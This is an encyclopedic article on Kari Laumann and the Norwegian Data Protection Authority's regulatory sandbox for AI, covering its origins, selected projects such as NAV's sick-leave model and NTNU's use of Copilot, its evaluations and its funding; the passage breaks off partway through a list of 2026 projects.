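# Kari Laumann and Norway's regulatory sandbox for artificial intelligence

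## Her career before the sandbox, 2006 to 2020

Kari Laumann is a Norwegian social scientist who works on artificial intelligence and privacy at Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority. She previously spent seven years at a public body that advises the Norwegian parliament on technology, and two years at the telecoms company Telenor. At Datatilsynet she led the work on *Artificial intelligence and privacy* (2018), an early report on how AI fits with European data protection law. In 2020 she led the development of its regulatory sandbox, through which the authority advises a few selected AI projects and publishes its conclusions. By June 2024 she headed the authority's Technology and Analysis Division, according to the conference profile *Ms. Kari Laumann*.

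### What Datatilsynet does

Datatilsynet supervises how companies and public bodies use personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified from it. This includes names and combinations of details that point to one individual. Datatilsynet's inspectors may demand documents such as risk assessments and training routines, and may ask for access to premises, equipment and the data themselves. If an organisation cannot account for how it uses personal data, the authority can fine it and can ban the activity temporarily or permanently.

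The authority also gives guidance. It publishes general guidelines and reports, and it advises on individual projects. An organisation whose plans carry a high risk for people's rights must first assess the impact on data protection, and if it cannot reduce the risk, it must consult the authority before it starts. The Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management (DFØ) evaluated the authority for the digitalisation ministry and referred to this double role in the title of its 2024 evaluation, *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* ("Both watchdog and guide dog?"). The roles are in tension because an organisation that brings an unfinished system to the authority for advice is showing it to the body that could later fine it.

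The law behind this work is mostly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Norway is not in the EU, but it adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area agreement and its own legislation. The GDPR began to apply in the EU on 25 May 2018. Datatilsynet had expected the Personal Data Act, which brings the regulation into Norwegian law, to take effect the same day, but the act dates from 15 June, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). It came into force later in 2018. The responsible ministry wrote in *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapporter for 2019* (2020) that organisations and individuals had become considerably more concerned with their duties and rights than a few years earlier.

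The new rules put more weight on the duty of an organisation developing AI to run its operations responsibly, and less on checks by the authority in advance. The organisation must have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and must be able to prove that it follows the rules. It therefore has to work out for itself how fairly general principles apply to a new technology.

### The Board of Technology, 2006 to 2013

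Laumann worked at the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) from 2006 to 2013, according to W@'s *Kari Laumann*, which gives her title as senior project manager. The board, an independent public body established in 1999, advises parliament and government on new technology and tries to start public debate before politicians have to decide. Teknologirådet's annual report, *Årsmelding 2008*, lists Laumann among a handful of project managers and records ten projects for the year, including care technology for the elderly, surveillance and nanomaterials. The board worked with both expert groups and lay people. For the care project, it held day-long workshops where 175 participants, including care workers, relatives and suppliers, discussed three fictional scenarios of old age in 2020.

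Laumann's credited work at Teknologirådet was about privacy. "Du bestemmer" ("You decide") is a set of teaching materials on privacy and online life, which Teknologirådet made with Datatilsynet and the Norwegian Centre for ICT in Education. The partners launched it for teenagers in 2007 and added a version for younger children in 2009. Teknologirådet's annual report for 2010 lists Laumann on the steering group with two people from Datatilsynet, the authority she later joined. In 2011 she led the work on two new modules, about blogging and online communities. Teknologirådet (2012) reported that more than 500,000 Norwegian pupils had used the materials.

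Datatilsynet and Teknologirådet continued their collaboration in January 2013 with a joint report on the state of privacy and a public meeting in Oslo, which they decided to make an annual event (Teknologirådet, 2014). *Personvern 2017* (Datatilsynet and Teknologirådet, 2017) covered personalisation and artificial intelligence, a year before Datatilsynet published its own report on AI.

### The 2018 report

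At Datatilsynet, Laumann worked on strategy, analysis and policy development. Public profiles don't give her start date, but they list her as the leader of the AI report. The report is dated January 2018, and the authority published it on 2 February, according to CR-online's *Norwegian Report on Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*. Datatilsynet issued it in its own name, so the positions in it are the authority's and not necessarily hers.

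The staff who prepared the report consulted AI developers and users, research institutes, Google, the campaign group Privacy International and other regulators, including the ICO, the UK data protection authority. Their impression was that most Norwegian sectors used AI cautiously and with a limited range of techniques. The Norwegian authority had also handled few AI cases. This helps explain why the report is mostly a forecast of where the law and the technology would conflict, with examples that are foreign or hypothetical and only a few from Norwegian practice.

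It explains that in machine learning, developers feed a program examples (the training data), the program finds patterns in them, and the result is a model that can be applied to new cases. Personal data can therefore be used both to train the model and to apply it to a person, and the GDPR covers both uses. More data does not always help, and even accurate data can produce a misleading model. When a US hospital tried to sort pneumonia patients by their risk of complications, its model placed those who also had asthma in the low-risk group. These patients survived more often, but only because doctors gave them more intensive treatment.

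The authority then took up four principles of the GDPR that machine learning puts under strain.

Fairness means that an organisation must use personal data with respect for the interests of the people concerned, in ways they could reasonably expect, and must prevent arbitrary discrimination. A model trained on skewed data will reproduce the skew. *Artificial intelligence and privacy* gives the example of an American system that predicts whether a convicted person will commit a new crime, for use in bail and sentencing. Journalists at ProPublica concluded that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones. The company behind the software disagreed, but would not let anyone examine its criteria and calculations. The authority held that sound statistical methods are not enough for fairness, because the training data must also be relevant and correct. If someone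 suspected discrimination, the authority could examine how the developers had chosen the data, built the algorithm and tested it before use.

Purpose limitation means that an organisation must state why it is collecting personal data when it collects them, and may not then use them for an incompatible purpose. Machine learning encourages reuse, since old data are often the cheapest training material. If a bank used a person's Facebook activity in the model that decides on her mortgage, the prediction might well improve, but she did not post for that purpose, and the authority said the bank would need her consent. In less clear cases the organisation must weigh factors such as the link between the old and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people the data describe.

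The authority was less sure about the exception for scientific research. The GDPR does not define research, though its preamble says the term should be read broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. Developing a model might sometimes qualify, but using one to assess a loan applicant does not, because the aim is not new knowledge. The end of development is easy to identify for a static model, which stops learning once it is in use. But a tool that supports doctors' decisions and learns from each patient is under development for as long as it is in use. The authority reached no conclusion on such models and wrote that the limits of research would need to be reconsidered once the new rules were in force.

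Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose needs. Developers often cannot know in advance what a model will learn, so they cannot say which data it needs. The authority pointed to the Norwegian Tax Administration, which had built a tool for choosing which tax returns to check. Its specialists tested about 500 variables and kept only 30. The authority took this as a sign that a model can work without all the available data. That is fair for the finished tool, but the specialists had to process all 500 variables to find out that 30 would do, so the example gives little guidance on minimising data during development, which is the harder problem. A more useful suggestion was to start with a small training set, add data gradually and stop when accuracy no longer improves. The principle also limits how far an organisation may intrude on the people in the data, for example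 by requiring it to hide their identities where it can.

Transparency means telling people, in clear language, what happens to their data. This is difficult when a model is a "black box", meaning that no one can say which features led to its result. The tax tool used only 30 variables, yet the specialists who built it said they did not necessarily know what gave a particular taxpayer a high risk score. A deep neural network, which passes data through many layers of weighted connections, is far harder to follow.

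A person's rights depend on whether a human or a machine takes the decision. The GDPR generally forbids decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It allows them where they are necessary for a contract, where the law permits them or where the person has explicitly consented. The organisation must then describe the model's logic in advance, and the person can insist that a human take the final decision. Whether the person can also demand an explanation afterwards was in dispute, because the regulation's preamble mentions such a right but the binding articles do not. Datatilsynet took the practical view that the organisation need not reveal the model's inner workings, but must let the person understand why the decision was made or what would have to change for the outcome to be different.

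The report went further for cases where a person makes the decision based on a model's recommendation. It acknowledged that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation in these cases, but held that the transparency principle requires a similar explanation. This is the boldest legal claim in the report, and it rests on a broad principle rather than a specific provision. But it matters in practice, because otherwise an organisation could avoid explaining its decisions by putting an employee at the end of the process.

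The report's general answer is that it is both possible and necessary to combine AI with data protection. Its recommendations differ by audience:

- Researchers and developers should look for methods that need less personal data and can explain their results, and should work in teams that include more than technologists.
- Suppliers should choose models that suit the buyer's privacy needs, limit the personal data used in training, and document how they meet the law.
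- Organisations that buy AI should assess the risks before the purchase and again during use, demand privacy protection as part of the design, and test regularly for discrimination.
- Legislators and ministries should make the public sector a good example, pay for research, keep the law up to date and see that the enforcement authorities have the expertise they need.

For the people whose data go into these systems, the report lists the rights they already have, such as access, correction and deletion.

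It also describes technical methods that might help. In federated learning, for example, each phone improves a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes. Differential privacy adds noise to a database's answers so no one can extract precise details about a single person. The authority had not evaluated any of these methods in practice and admitted that some might not yet be technically suitable.

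The recommendation about expertise also applied to Datatilsynet. At the time it carried out few checks inside IT systems, and it expected to need more. It thought it might have to hire outside specialists to inspect an AI system thoroughly. It also said that producing the report had been a learning process for its staff.

### Telenor, and back to Datatilsynet

Later in 2018 Laumann was working for Telenor, the Norwegian telecoms group. The slides for her talk *Privacy in Telenor* (2018), from 15 November that year, give her title as "VP, Global Privacy Asia". W@ describes the job as two years in Bangkok, with responsibility for privacy in the company's Asian business units. She had moved from regulation to a company that had to follow privacy rules. Her talk covered operational privacy challenges, as well as AI, ethics and privacy. It also presented privacy as a strategic advantage. The Datatilsynet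 report contained a similar message for politicians, that protecting personal data could give Norwegian industry a competitive edge.

Neither W@ nor OECD's *Kari Laumann* dates her years at Telenor, but the slides help establish the order of her jobs. She first led the report at Datatilsynet, then worked for Telenor, and was back at the authority in 2020 to build the sandbox. The exact months are unclear. If the Telenor posting lasted two years and had begun by the time of the talk, it ended by November 2020.

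## Setting up the sandbox, 2020 to 2021

Datatilsynet wanted a sandbox before the government promised one. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025), which draws on interviews with three Datatilsynet officials, reports that the authority began lobbying for regulatory sandboxes a few years before 2020, partly because of a field trip to England and its contact with the ICO.

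The idea comes from finance. Regulators in several countries had let firms test new products on a limited number of customers, for a limited time and under close supervision, according to Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen (2023) in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens*, an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, already ran such a sandbox, and Datatilsynet observed one of its projects in 2020. The ICO's sandbox was a closer model because it dealt with personal data and offered companies legal support without exempting them from any rules.

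In January 2020 the Norwegian government published a national strategy for AI, which included a privacy sandbox under Datatilsynet. The government expected the sandbox to help companies understand the rules better and get their products into use sooner, and to help the authorities learn about new technology early enough to spot the risks and write guidance. The Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation granted NOK 3 million for 2020, and Datatilsynet spent the second half of the year preparing. At this stage the sandbox was a two-year trial.

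According to Datatilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport for 2020*, the authority hired a project manager who started in late September. The report does not name them, but W@ calls Laumann the project manager for the new sandbox, and OECD writes that she "had the lead" in building it. If she was the person hired in September, she had left Telenor by then. She shared the work with a group of staff from several disciplines. The director of the department for technology, analysis and security had the main responsibility, and the project manager reported monthly to a steering group made up of the authority's management.

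The pandemic disrupted much of the authority's plans for 2020. It dropped one of its three priority projects and scaled down another, but the sandbox kept to its schedule. The authority's director, Bjørn Erik Thon, wrote that the sandbox had taken few resources from other tasks because it had its own funding. That year the authority also banned Norway's contact-tracing app, Smittestopp, for breaching data protection law, so companies had a recent example of its powers when it asked them to bring in their unfinished systems.

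### What companies asked for

Before opening for applications, the authority asked potential users what they needed. It invited comments on its website, met organisations one by one and held six digital workshops. About 60 organisations responded. The ICO and Finanstilsynet also shared internal documents and experience from their own sandboxes.

Laumann recalled the companies' answers in IGF's *Sandboxes for Data Governance* (2023), a panel at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Companies told the authority that they had the rules and some guidance, and were starting to use AI, but did not know how the rules would work in practice. They asked whether being transparent meant opening the black box, what a fair algorithm looked like, and how they could minimise data when AI needs so much of it. Datatilsynet had discussed transparency, fairness and data minimisation in its 2018 report. Laumann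 added that Europe had few legal precedents at the time.

One written answer has survived. The technology forum of Juristforbundet, the Norwegian lawyers' association, wrote it after a consultation meeting on 29 October. The forum asked when developers may use sensitive data, such as health information, in machine learning, and how to assess the impact on privacy at each stage of development, from collecting the data to putting the system into use. It wanted the authority to publish results during the projects and to make them as concrete as possible, with tools, examples and step-by-step methods.

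Because the authority would be helping some companies and not their competitors, the lawyers asked it to counteract any distortion of competition. They also thought that work in the sandbox might shift the balance between interests that the law was meant to protect. If anyone proposed a change in the rules, they wanted an open account of whether it would alter that balance.

Their letter began by describing sandboxes as places where companies can test products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. Financial sandboxes work roughly this way, but Datatilsynet was planning something different.

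### The talk to Digdir

Laumann presented the plans on 25 November 2020 to a forum run by Digdir, the Norwegian digitalisation agency, six days before applications were due to open. In her slides, *Hvorfor en sandkasse om personvern og KI?* ("Why a sandbox on privacy and AI?"), she said the overall aim was to stimulate ethical and responsible AI, and summed up the argument as "privacy + innovation = true" (Laumann, 2020).

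Laumann divided the aims by who would benefit. Companies would understand the requirements better and find weaknesses while they could still build privacy into the product. Their solutions could then serve as models for others. The authority would learn how AI systems work and use that experience to write guidance. Individuals and society would get new services that people could trust because their privacy had been looked after during development.

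The slides also listed what the authority might do in the sandbox. It could help a company assess the consequences for privacy, suggest technical and legal solutions, and help weigh the need for a system against its drawbacks for users. It might also carry out an "informal inspection" to show what requirements a company could face. The advisers came from a supervisory body, but officials whom Paul and Åm interviewed in 2024 were firm that the sandbox is not a compliance check.

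Laumann defined a regulatory sandbox as a controlled test environment where companies experiment while the authorities follow along. The definition fits the financial sandboxes better than her own sandbox, because Datatilsynet could not offer a test platform or any technical infrastructure and mainly held a series of meetings.

She ended by asking the audience which topics the sandbox should cover, how the authority should organise it and what kind of output would be useful. The lawyers' association had answered the same questions. Her list of contributors included two of her former employers, Telenor and the Board of Technology, as well as the bank DNB, Ullevål hospital in Oslo, the police and several trade unions and universities.

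### From application to exit report

The authority opened the first round on 1 December 2020 with a digital seminar that about 400 people followed. The minister for digitalisation, Linda Hofstad Helleland, spoke at the seminar. About 60 people came to an information meeting for potential applicants later that month. Applications were due by 15 January 2021.

Stenstadvold and colleagues set out the four criteria in the authority's framework for the sandbox. A project had to:

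- use AI or otherwise involve it, whether the organisation was developing a system or using a finished one
- benefit individuals or society
- be likely to gain from taking part
- fall under the Norwegian authority's supervision.

These requirements are easy to meet, and the main selection came afterwards. An internal committee with staff from several disciplines interviewed every applicant. An external group helped judge the benefit to society. Its members came from Innovation Norway, the Norwegian Computing Center, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud and Tekna, a union for graduates in science and technology. The authority's management made the final choice. It looked for a mix of large and small organisations from the public and private sectors, and for questions where the law was uncertain and the answer would help others too. Applicants also had to accept publicity. Datatilsynet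 describes the arrangement as free guidance in exchange for full openness about the assessments.

After admitting a project, the authority settled its scope with the applicant at their first meeting. They chose a few of the questions in the application that they could manage in the time available, considering what outsiders might learn. They wrote these questions and the agreed activities into an individual project plan.

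The main work took place in workshops, with three to five planned over three to six months. Lawyers, technologists, social scientists and communication staff from the authority were to take part as needed. One official told Paul and Åm that a project normally took about half of a project manager's time and that two other staff members usually worked on it.

The authority then took main responsibility for writing an exit report. Laumann told the IGF panel that each report explains what the participants did, discussed and concluded. Her reason for publishing them was that "by helping one, we help many". This is also the best justification for spending so much time on one company, but it holds only if other developers read the reports and recognise their own problems in them.

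### The legal limits

The sandbox gives only guidance. The authority cannot exempt participants from the law, and it does not approve their products. Its conclusions are not binding, so participants may ignore them, but participants remain responsible for any breach of the law. The authority gives no grants and contributes only its staff's time, free of charge.

The guidance mostly concerns the GDPR and the Personal Data Act. The authority can also advise on other privacy rules it enforces, such as those for police databases and patient records. It can bring in other regulators for related areas of law.

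Participants do get one informal assurance. Dresner and Linkomies reported in *Norway’s DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications* that the authority had "no intention" of taking corrective measures against organisations while they were in the sandbox. The assurance only states how the authority plans to use its powers. Once a project ends, the authority can inspect the system and fine the company like any other. Whether the assurance amounts to an exemption in practice is disputed.

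According to Stenstadvold and colleagues, many applications in the first couple of rounds focused more on the legal basis for using personal data than on the topics the authority wanted to explore. The evaluators suspected that applicants had misunderstood what a regulatory sandbox was. But the legal basis was also a serious obstacle for AI projects, and one of the first four participants came with that problem.

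### The first four projects

The authority received 25 applications, 14 from the private sector and 11 from the public sector, and admitted four projects. Laumann discussed the selection in Tech Brew's *To regulate AI, try playing in a sandbox*, a 2021 article that called the Norwegian scheme the world's first sandbox specifically for AI. The authority had picked projects that raised some of the problems it heard about most often. The round started in mid-March 2021.

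- Secure Practice, an information security start-up, wanted to tailor security training to individual employees. Its questions were about transparency and data minimisation.
- Age Labs, a start-up that analyses blood samples, needed help with anonymisation, which means changing data so that no one can trace them back to a person.
- The AVT project wanted to use data from pupils' digital schoolwork to assess them and adapt their teaching. The partners were the local authorities' association KS, Oslo's education agency and SLATE, a research centre at the University of Bergen, which announced the project's admission in SLATE's *AVT project selected for Datatilsynet's Responsible AI sandbox* (2021). The project raised questions of fairness, transparency, data minimisation and consent where children are concerned.
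- NAV, the labour and welfare administration, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would still need follow-up two months later, so that it could avoid unnecessary meetings. It was unsure whether it had a legal basis for using their data to develop the model.

NAV's project also shows how the data protection principles of fairness and data minimisation can conflict. To check whether a model discriminates against a group, NAV might need information about people that the model does not use. Datatilsynet pointed out that testing for fairness can therefore mean processing more personal data. NAV's advisers also had to understand the model well enough to judge its predictions independently, whether or not they followed them.

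NAV and all three AVT partners were on Laumann's list of organisations that had contributed to the consultation, while neither start-up was. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because organisations that had already worked on these problems were more likely both to answer a consultation and to write a good application. But it gives some support to the lawyers' worry about who would benefit.

Laumann told Tech Brew that the sandbox would cost NOK 9 million in 2021 (about $1.1 million at the time), including salaries, administration and communications. The authority held a second round that autumn and again took four projects. The budget averages a little over NOK 1 million for each of the eight projects, although some of the money went on publicity and work on the second round continued into 2022. Laumann said there was already a good deal of general guidance but "people are asking for examples",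 and she expected the sandbox to produce some that others could use.

### Secure Practice

Secure Practice, which sells to employers, planned a service that would collect data about a client's employees, combine the data into profiles and sort the employees by the security risk they posed. Each employee would then get training suited to their category. This could spare people courses they do not need, but it would also create a record of which employees are a risk, in a service their employer pays for.

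Erlend Andreas Gjære, chief executive and co-founder of Secure Practice, joined to learn what "privacy by design", the GDPR's rule that developers build in privacy from the start, required of him. He said that learning this early reduced the legal risk and helped make a better product. During the sandbox project, the company built a simpler version of the tool without profiling. Gjære expected the project to end in September 2021 and hoped to add the collection of employee data soon after.

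Secure Practice and the authority held four workshops.

The first was about which data a client could collect on its employees. Almost any information about how people behave at work might make a risk profile more accurate, but data minimisation means the employer may only use what it needs to choose the right training.

In the second, they discussed the company's role as a data processor. Under the GDPR, a processor handles personal data on behalf of another organisation, the controller, which decides why and how to use the data and carries most of the legal duties. If a supplier of training software also uses the employees' data for its own purposes, such as improving its product, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

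The third workshop was an assessment of the risks to employees' privacy, and the last was about transparency. Secure Practice had to work out how to explain the data to both the employers who buy the service and the employees it profiles.

Between workshops, a lawyer from the authority helped the company prepare for the next one, for example by putting together the material for the risk assessment. Gjære said this lawyer was fully dedicated to his project. The company also joined the other participants for two shared workshops, on anonymisation and machine learning. Few start-ups could expect that much attention from a regulator's ordinary guidance.

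According to Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects*, the authority published the exit report on 8 March 2022, about six months after Gjære had expected the work to end. The reports on NAV and AVT came out the same month, but the collection contains none on Age Labs. As with every project, the authority marked its recommendations to Secure Practice as guidance. The company could show clients how the authority had reasoned about the service, but could not tell them the authority had approved it.

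## What the sandbox found and how it changed, 2021 to 2026

NAV joined the first round with a model that was almost ready to use and a thorough legal assessment of its own, so its project was more of a quality check than a joint development. But the project ended in doubt about whether NAV could lawfully build the model. The projects on schools and online grooming faced the same problem of finding a legal basis for training a model on personal data.

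### NAV's sick-leave predictions

When someone has been on sick leave for 26 weeks, NAV must hold a meeting with them, their employer and whoever certified them as sick, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. NAV has to decide by week 17 whether to hold it, so its advisers must guess who will have recovered by week 26. NAV's model would predict the length of the absence and show the adviser three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one. The adviser would then decide whether to hold the meeting.

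Datatilsynet's exit report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), assessed the use of the model separately from its development. The GDPR lets a public body use personal data when necessary to exercise its official authority, but the task must have support in national law. Norwegian law requires NAV to consider whether to hold the meeting and lets it collect information for its work. Datatilsynet therefore accepted that NAV could have a legal basis for using the model to help decide a person's case.

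To develop the model, NAV needed data about a large number of people who were no longer on sick leave, including their diagnoses, earlier absences and free text from their sick notes. The authority thought that a natural reading of the law did not cover this. It called NAV's legal basis for development "doubtful", because more intrusive processing requires a clearer law. Without a legal basis for developing the model, NAV could not use it either. Paul and Åm go further than the exit report and write that NAV had no sufficient legal basis, while the report leaves the final assessment to NAV.

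NAV also hoped to eventually automate the decision on whether to call a person to a meeting. The authority thought the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions could apply to a decision to call a meeting, because the person has to attend and may in the worst case lose their sickness benefit if they do not. A decision not to call a meeting might fall outside the ban, as long as the person had a real opportunity to ask for one. The authority added that a decision could become automatic in practice even with an adviser involved, if the adviser was too busy to do anything but accept the prediction.

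The authority advised that NAV would need a clear basis in legislation to develop the model further, and that a public consultation on such a law would also give democratic support to the use of AI in public administration. When Paul and Åm wrote their study, published in December 2025, apparently nothing had come of this advice. This surprised the officials they interviewed, given NAV's size and political influence.

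### Learning analytics in schools

AVT's system for analysing pupils' schoolwork drew on several digital tools, showed the results to both pupils and teachers, and recommended further learning material. SLATE's director, Barbara Wasson, said most of the literature on such systems was theoretical, while AVT was putting one into use across a municipality (SLATE). An associate professor of law joined the sandbox work, according to SLATE (2021).

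Norwegian schools must provide good teaching and help each pupil progress. The project partners and the authority discussed whether this duty was a "legal obligation" that justified processing the data, or whether the schools had to rely on the GDPR's public-interest provision. Paul and Åm report that the authority chose the latter, which they describe as the stricter of the two. The authority did not find it evident that schools needed a data-heavy system tracking pupils' performance in order to do their job. After two workshops on the legal basis, it concluded that existing national law did not give the project enough support.

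The government was preparing changes to the Education Act, and the authority advised the partners to use this opportunity to get a legal basis for training the model.

The government-appointed Expert Group for learning analytics was also considering whether the sector needed new rules. Wasson was a member, and two of the project's partners gave the group a presentation on AVT. In its 2023 report, the group found considerable demand in education for clear guidelines on data protection and AI. But it had struggled to find good examples of learning analytics in Norwegian education and wrote that little was known about how it worked in practice. This lack of evidence supports the authority's doubts about AVT, since it is hard to show that schools need to process so much data about children when so little is known about the benefits.

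### PrevBot and online grooming

The Norwegian Police University College wanted to develop PrevBot, a tool that would monitor the open internet for grooming, in which an adult builds contact with a child to abuse them sexually. The college planned to train it on chat logs from criminal cases where a court had found that grooming took place. PrevBot would flag suspicious conversations as they happened, so the police could step in before any abuse. It would also estimate the age and sex of the people in the chat.

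PrevBot was only a concept when it entered the sandbox in 2023, so Datatilsynet concentrated on whether the college could lawfully do the research. *The Norwegian Police University College*, Datatilsynet's summary of the exit report from March 2024, sets out how it could. Datatilsynet also considered it ethical to start research using data from criminal cases. But it warned that permission for the research might have little value if the police could not lawfully use the finished tool, which would have to analyse the conversations of random people as well as offenders and victims.

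Paul and Åm's account is less favourable to the project. They say the authority found insufficient basis in the Police Databases Act for using old case records in the risk assessment, and no basis for collecting live chats to train the model on people's "linguistic fingerprints". The two accounts may be compatible, since research and police work can have different legal bases. At the launch of the exit report, officials said it had taken 10 to 12 pages to address training on real cases, and that the answer was closer to "do it this way" than to a clear yes or no.

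The college intended PrevBot for prevention, but the authority was also concerned that there could be pressure to use it to collect evidence and pursue offenders. It recommended that the college identify unacceptable uses early and try to prevent them through the design. One official told Paul and Åm that the tool could make society better but also had "the potential of being a mass surveillance tool".

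The government has since proposed rules for testing and developing police information systems in *Høring* (Regjeringen, 2024), a consultation paper from November 2024. A later government bill (Regjeringen) would amend the Police Databases Act for this purpose. It is unclear whether PrevBot influenced the proposals.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot at NTNU

In 2024 the authority prioritized generative AI. It admitted the Directorate of Health, which wanted to adapt health information to different groups, and Juridisk ABC, a company with an AI tool for legal advice. The report on Juridisk ABC's tool came out on 11 December 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Norway* (2024).

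The third participant was the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which has 9,000 employees and 43,000 students. It wanted to know whether a large public body could use Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. NTNU mapped 15 typical administrative processes and chose three to test: gathering information for a report, taking minutes and handling cases by email. It gave 15 employees full access to Copilot.

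Copilot can use any document or email that its user can open. That includes health information, such as a student's request for special exam arrangements because of an illness. Copilot can also find an old file that colleagues forgot to restrict, which the user might never have found, and put its contents into an answer. It can even create new sensitive information, for instance by assessing the feelings of people in a meeting.

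The main advice in Datatilsynet's *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024) was that an organisation must have its own data in order before turning on Copilot. It must then decide which tasks the tool is for and check the legal basis for each one. It will normally also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. NTNU had assessed Copilot as a whole, without looking at specific uses of personal data. Datatilsynet praised the university's work but found that this assessment did not meet the GDPR's requirements.

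Another problem was that Copilot logs each employee's requests, and NTNU's administrators could read the log. The authority thought this probably fell under Norway's ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment, although an exception for running the network might apply.

It concluded that Norwegian organisations could use Copilot, but "not for everyone and not for everything". NTNU had itself found that its data were not in good enough order, and it chose to start with selected roles and proceed in small steps rather than introduce the tool across the university.

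The advice on Copilot was the most practical of the four results, because other organisations could follow the same steps. But the project did not examine Microsoft's role under the GDPR or the transfer of data outside Europe, and both could affect whether an organisation may use Copilot. The advice also concerns Copilot as it was in 2024, when customers could not, for example, turn off its access to a user's mailbox.

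### What the evaluators found in 2023

Stenstadvold and colleagues, from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang, finished their evaluation of the sandbox in May 2023. They held 25 interviews or conversations: six with project participants, two with the authority's staff and managers, four with ministries that funded the sandbox, and 13 with outside experts and others. A technologist and a lawyer also reviewed the exit reports for them. They did not examine whether the sandbox was worth its cost.

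The participants were very positive about the sandbox. They valued having a critical discussion partner, and several thought the authority's assessments carried more weight than a law firm's. One said that the company now knew the risks and its responsibilities, so it could launch its product and approach customers. The evaluators thought it unlikely that participants could have got the same benefits elsewhere. This is good evidence that the sandbox helped those it admitted, although the advice was free, which gave them little reason to criticise it.

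Some participants in the first round had expected a more finished method, and felt that they and the authority were working it out as they went. Several wanted more technical expertise. The authority's staff acknowledged that they sometimes assumed a project had to solve its legal problems first, when a technical change might have removed them. Both sides agreed that the authority took too long to approve the exit reports.

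The benefit to everyone else was much less certain, although it is the main justification for the sandbox. The technologist found that some exit reports gave developers solid advice while others were superficial. The lawyer noted that they rarely referred to existing practice or to guidance from other data protection authorities. Outside experts thought the sandbox mostly reached "the congregation", people who already followed the authority's work. Its newsletter had grown from 115 recipients in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023, and its podcast usually had 600 to 800 listeners. The authority did little to measure who used its material or what they did with it.

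The number of applications had also fallen, from 25 in the first round to 21 in the second, 11 in the third and six in the fourth, which closed in February 2023. The authority attributed this to less publicity and, in the third round, to a clearer description of the projects it wanted. The evaluators did not think fewer applications were necessarily a problem if they were more relevant, but pointed out that it would be harder to put together a varied group of participants.

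They recommended more technical expertise, more in-depth reports for developers, and more reports that compare several projects on one theme. The authority had already published its first comparative report, on transparency, in January 2023.

### Partner and enforcer

By the end of 2024 the authority had run 16 projects. Paul and Åm count nine that dealt directly with public services or administration and four more with some connection to the public sector. This emphasis did not come from the applicants, since private organisations submitted 41 of the 63 applications in the first four rounds. The officials said it was unintended. Paul and Åm attribute it to the authority's preference for mature projects with public value and partners who can set aside staff, which favours large public bodies over start-ups.

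The two researchers conducted three interviews between August and October 2024 and also studied project plans, exit reports, annual reports and seminar transcripts. They do not name the officials they interviewed, so it is unknown whether Laumann was one of them. Their study is mainly about how the authority's staff understood their role and includes no interviews with sandbox participants.

Its main concern is that the authority could lose its critical distance as an enforcer if its staff get used to treating developers as partners. Officials said they had previously kept their distance from organisations that asked for advice, but in the sandbox they looked for solutions with them. The 2023 evaluators had found that this was difficult for some staff. Case handlers used to inspections had to adjust to a new role, and some lawyers did not want to give advice unless they were completely sure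 of it.

The officials answered that the sandbox makes them better enforcers. One said it teaches them about the context in which organisations process data, which helps with case management, enforcement and guidance. This is plausible, because an inspector who has seen how developers build a model will know what to ask for. But the officials gave no example of an inspection where this had helped. Paul and Åm also identify no case where the authority was lenient towards a former participant, so both the concern and the reply are still predictions.

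The authority told NAV and AVT that their legal basis was doubtful or insufficient, and published this, which is some indirect evidence that it had not become too close to them. But it also looked for ways to get the law changed. An official who had worked with NAV said that when legal barriers hindered innovation, the staff would take up the issue, for example by pressing the ministry for new legislation. Paul and Åm find this problematic because the barriers are part of the data protection law that the authority enforces.

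That criticism is only partly convincing. The GDPR requires a basis in national law for this kind of processing, and the authority enforces that requirement when it tells a public body to get one through an open legislative process. But the authority also regularly comments on bills as an independent voice for privacy, and it may be less independent when it has already helped a participant argue for the change.

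The authority is also less open about which projects it turns away. Officials said they exclude projects that are clearly illegal or have little public value, but could not give Paul and Åm details of any project they had turned away.

The sandbox most clearly affects enforcement by taking up staff time. In 2023 the authority had 68 employees, received more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. One official said they sometimes had to give up enforcement work to run the sandbox, and that it was "really hard to prioritize resources". The evaluators were less worried, because the sandbox had its own funding to compensate for the project managers it borrowed from other departments. But staff also told them that when specialists were away, their ordinary work was not fully covered.

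The authority does not follow up on projects once they end. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project", one official said. Another thought it fairly unlikely that the authority would return to a participant with an enforcement action, given its resources for inspections. Without follow-up, the authority may never learn whether a participant took its advice or whether the advice worked. This also weakens the officials' argument about learning, because they mostly see systems before people have started using them.

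### Permanent funding and a wider scope

By 2022 six ministries were funding the trial, contributing NOK 9.2 million that year. In autumn 2022 the government proposed making the sandbox permanent and extending it from AI to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general. In its instructions for 2023, the ministry explained that many organisations avoided using the freedom the GDPR gave them because they feared strict penalties. The sandbox was therefore partly a response to fear of the authority's own powers. Funding for the sandbox in 2026 is NOK 6 million.

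In its annual report for 2025, Datatilsynet lists the sandbox as its second priority area, after children and young people. It published two exit reports in the first half of that year, one on Mobai's system for checking identity with biometrics and encryption, and the other on how Akershus University Hospital (Ahus) could offer digital home monitoring to patients who cannot use the technology themselves.

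The next four reports, from February 2026, came from a joint sandbox with the financial regulator, Finanstilsynet. According to Datatilsynet, the projects were about:

- sharing information between payment providers to stop fraud
- collecting and sharing more data from BankID, an electronic identity service
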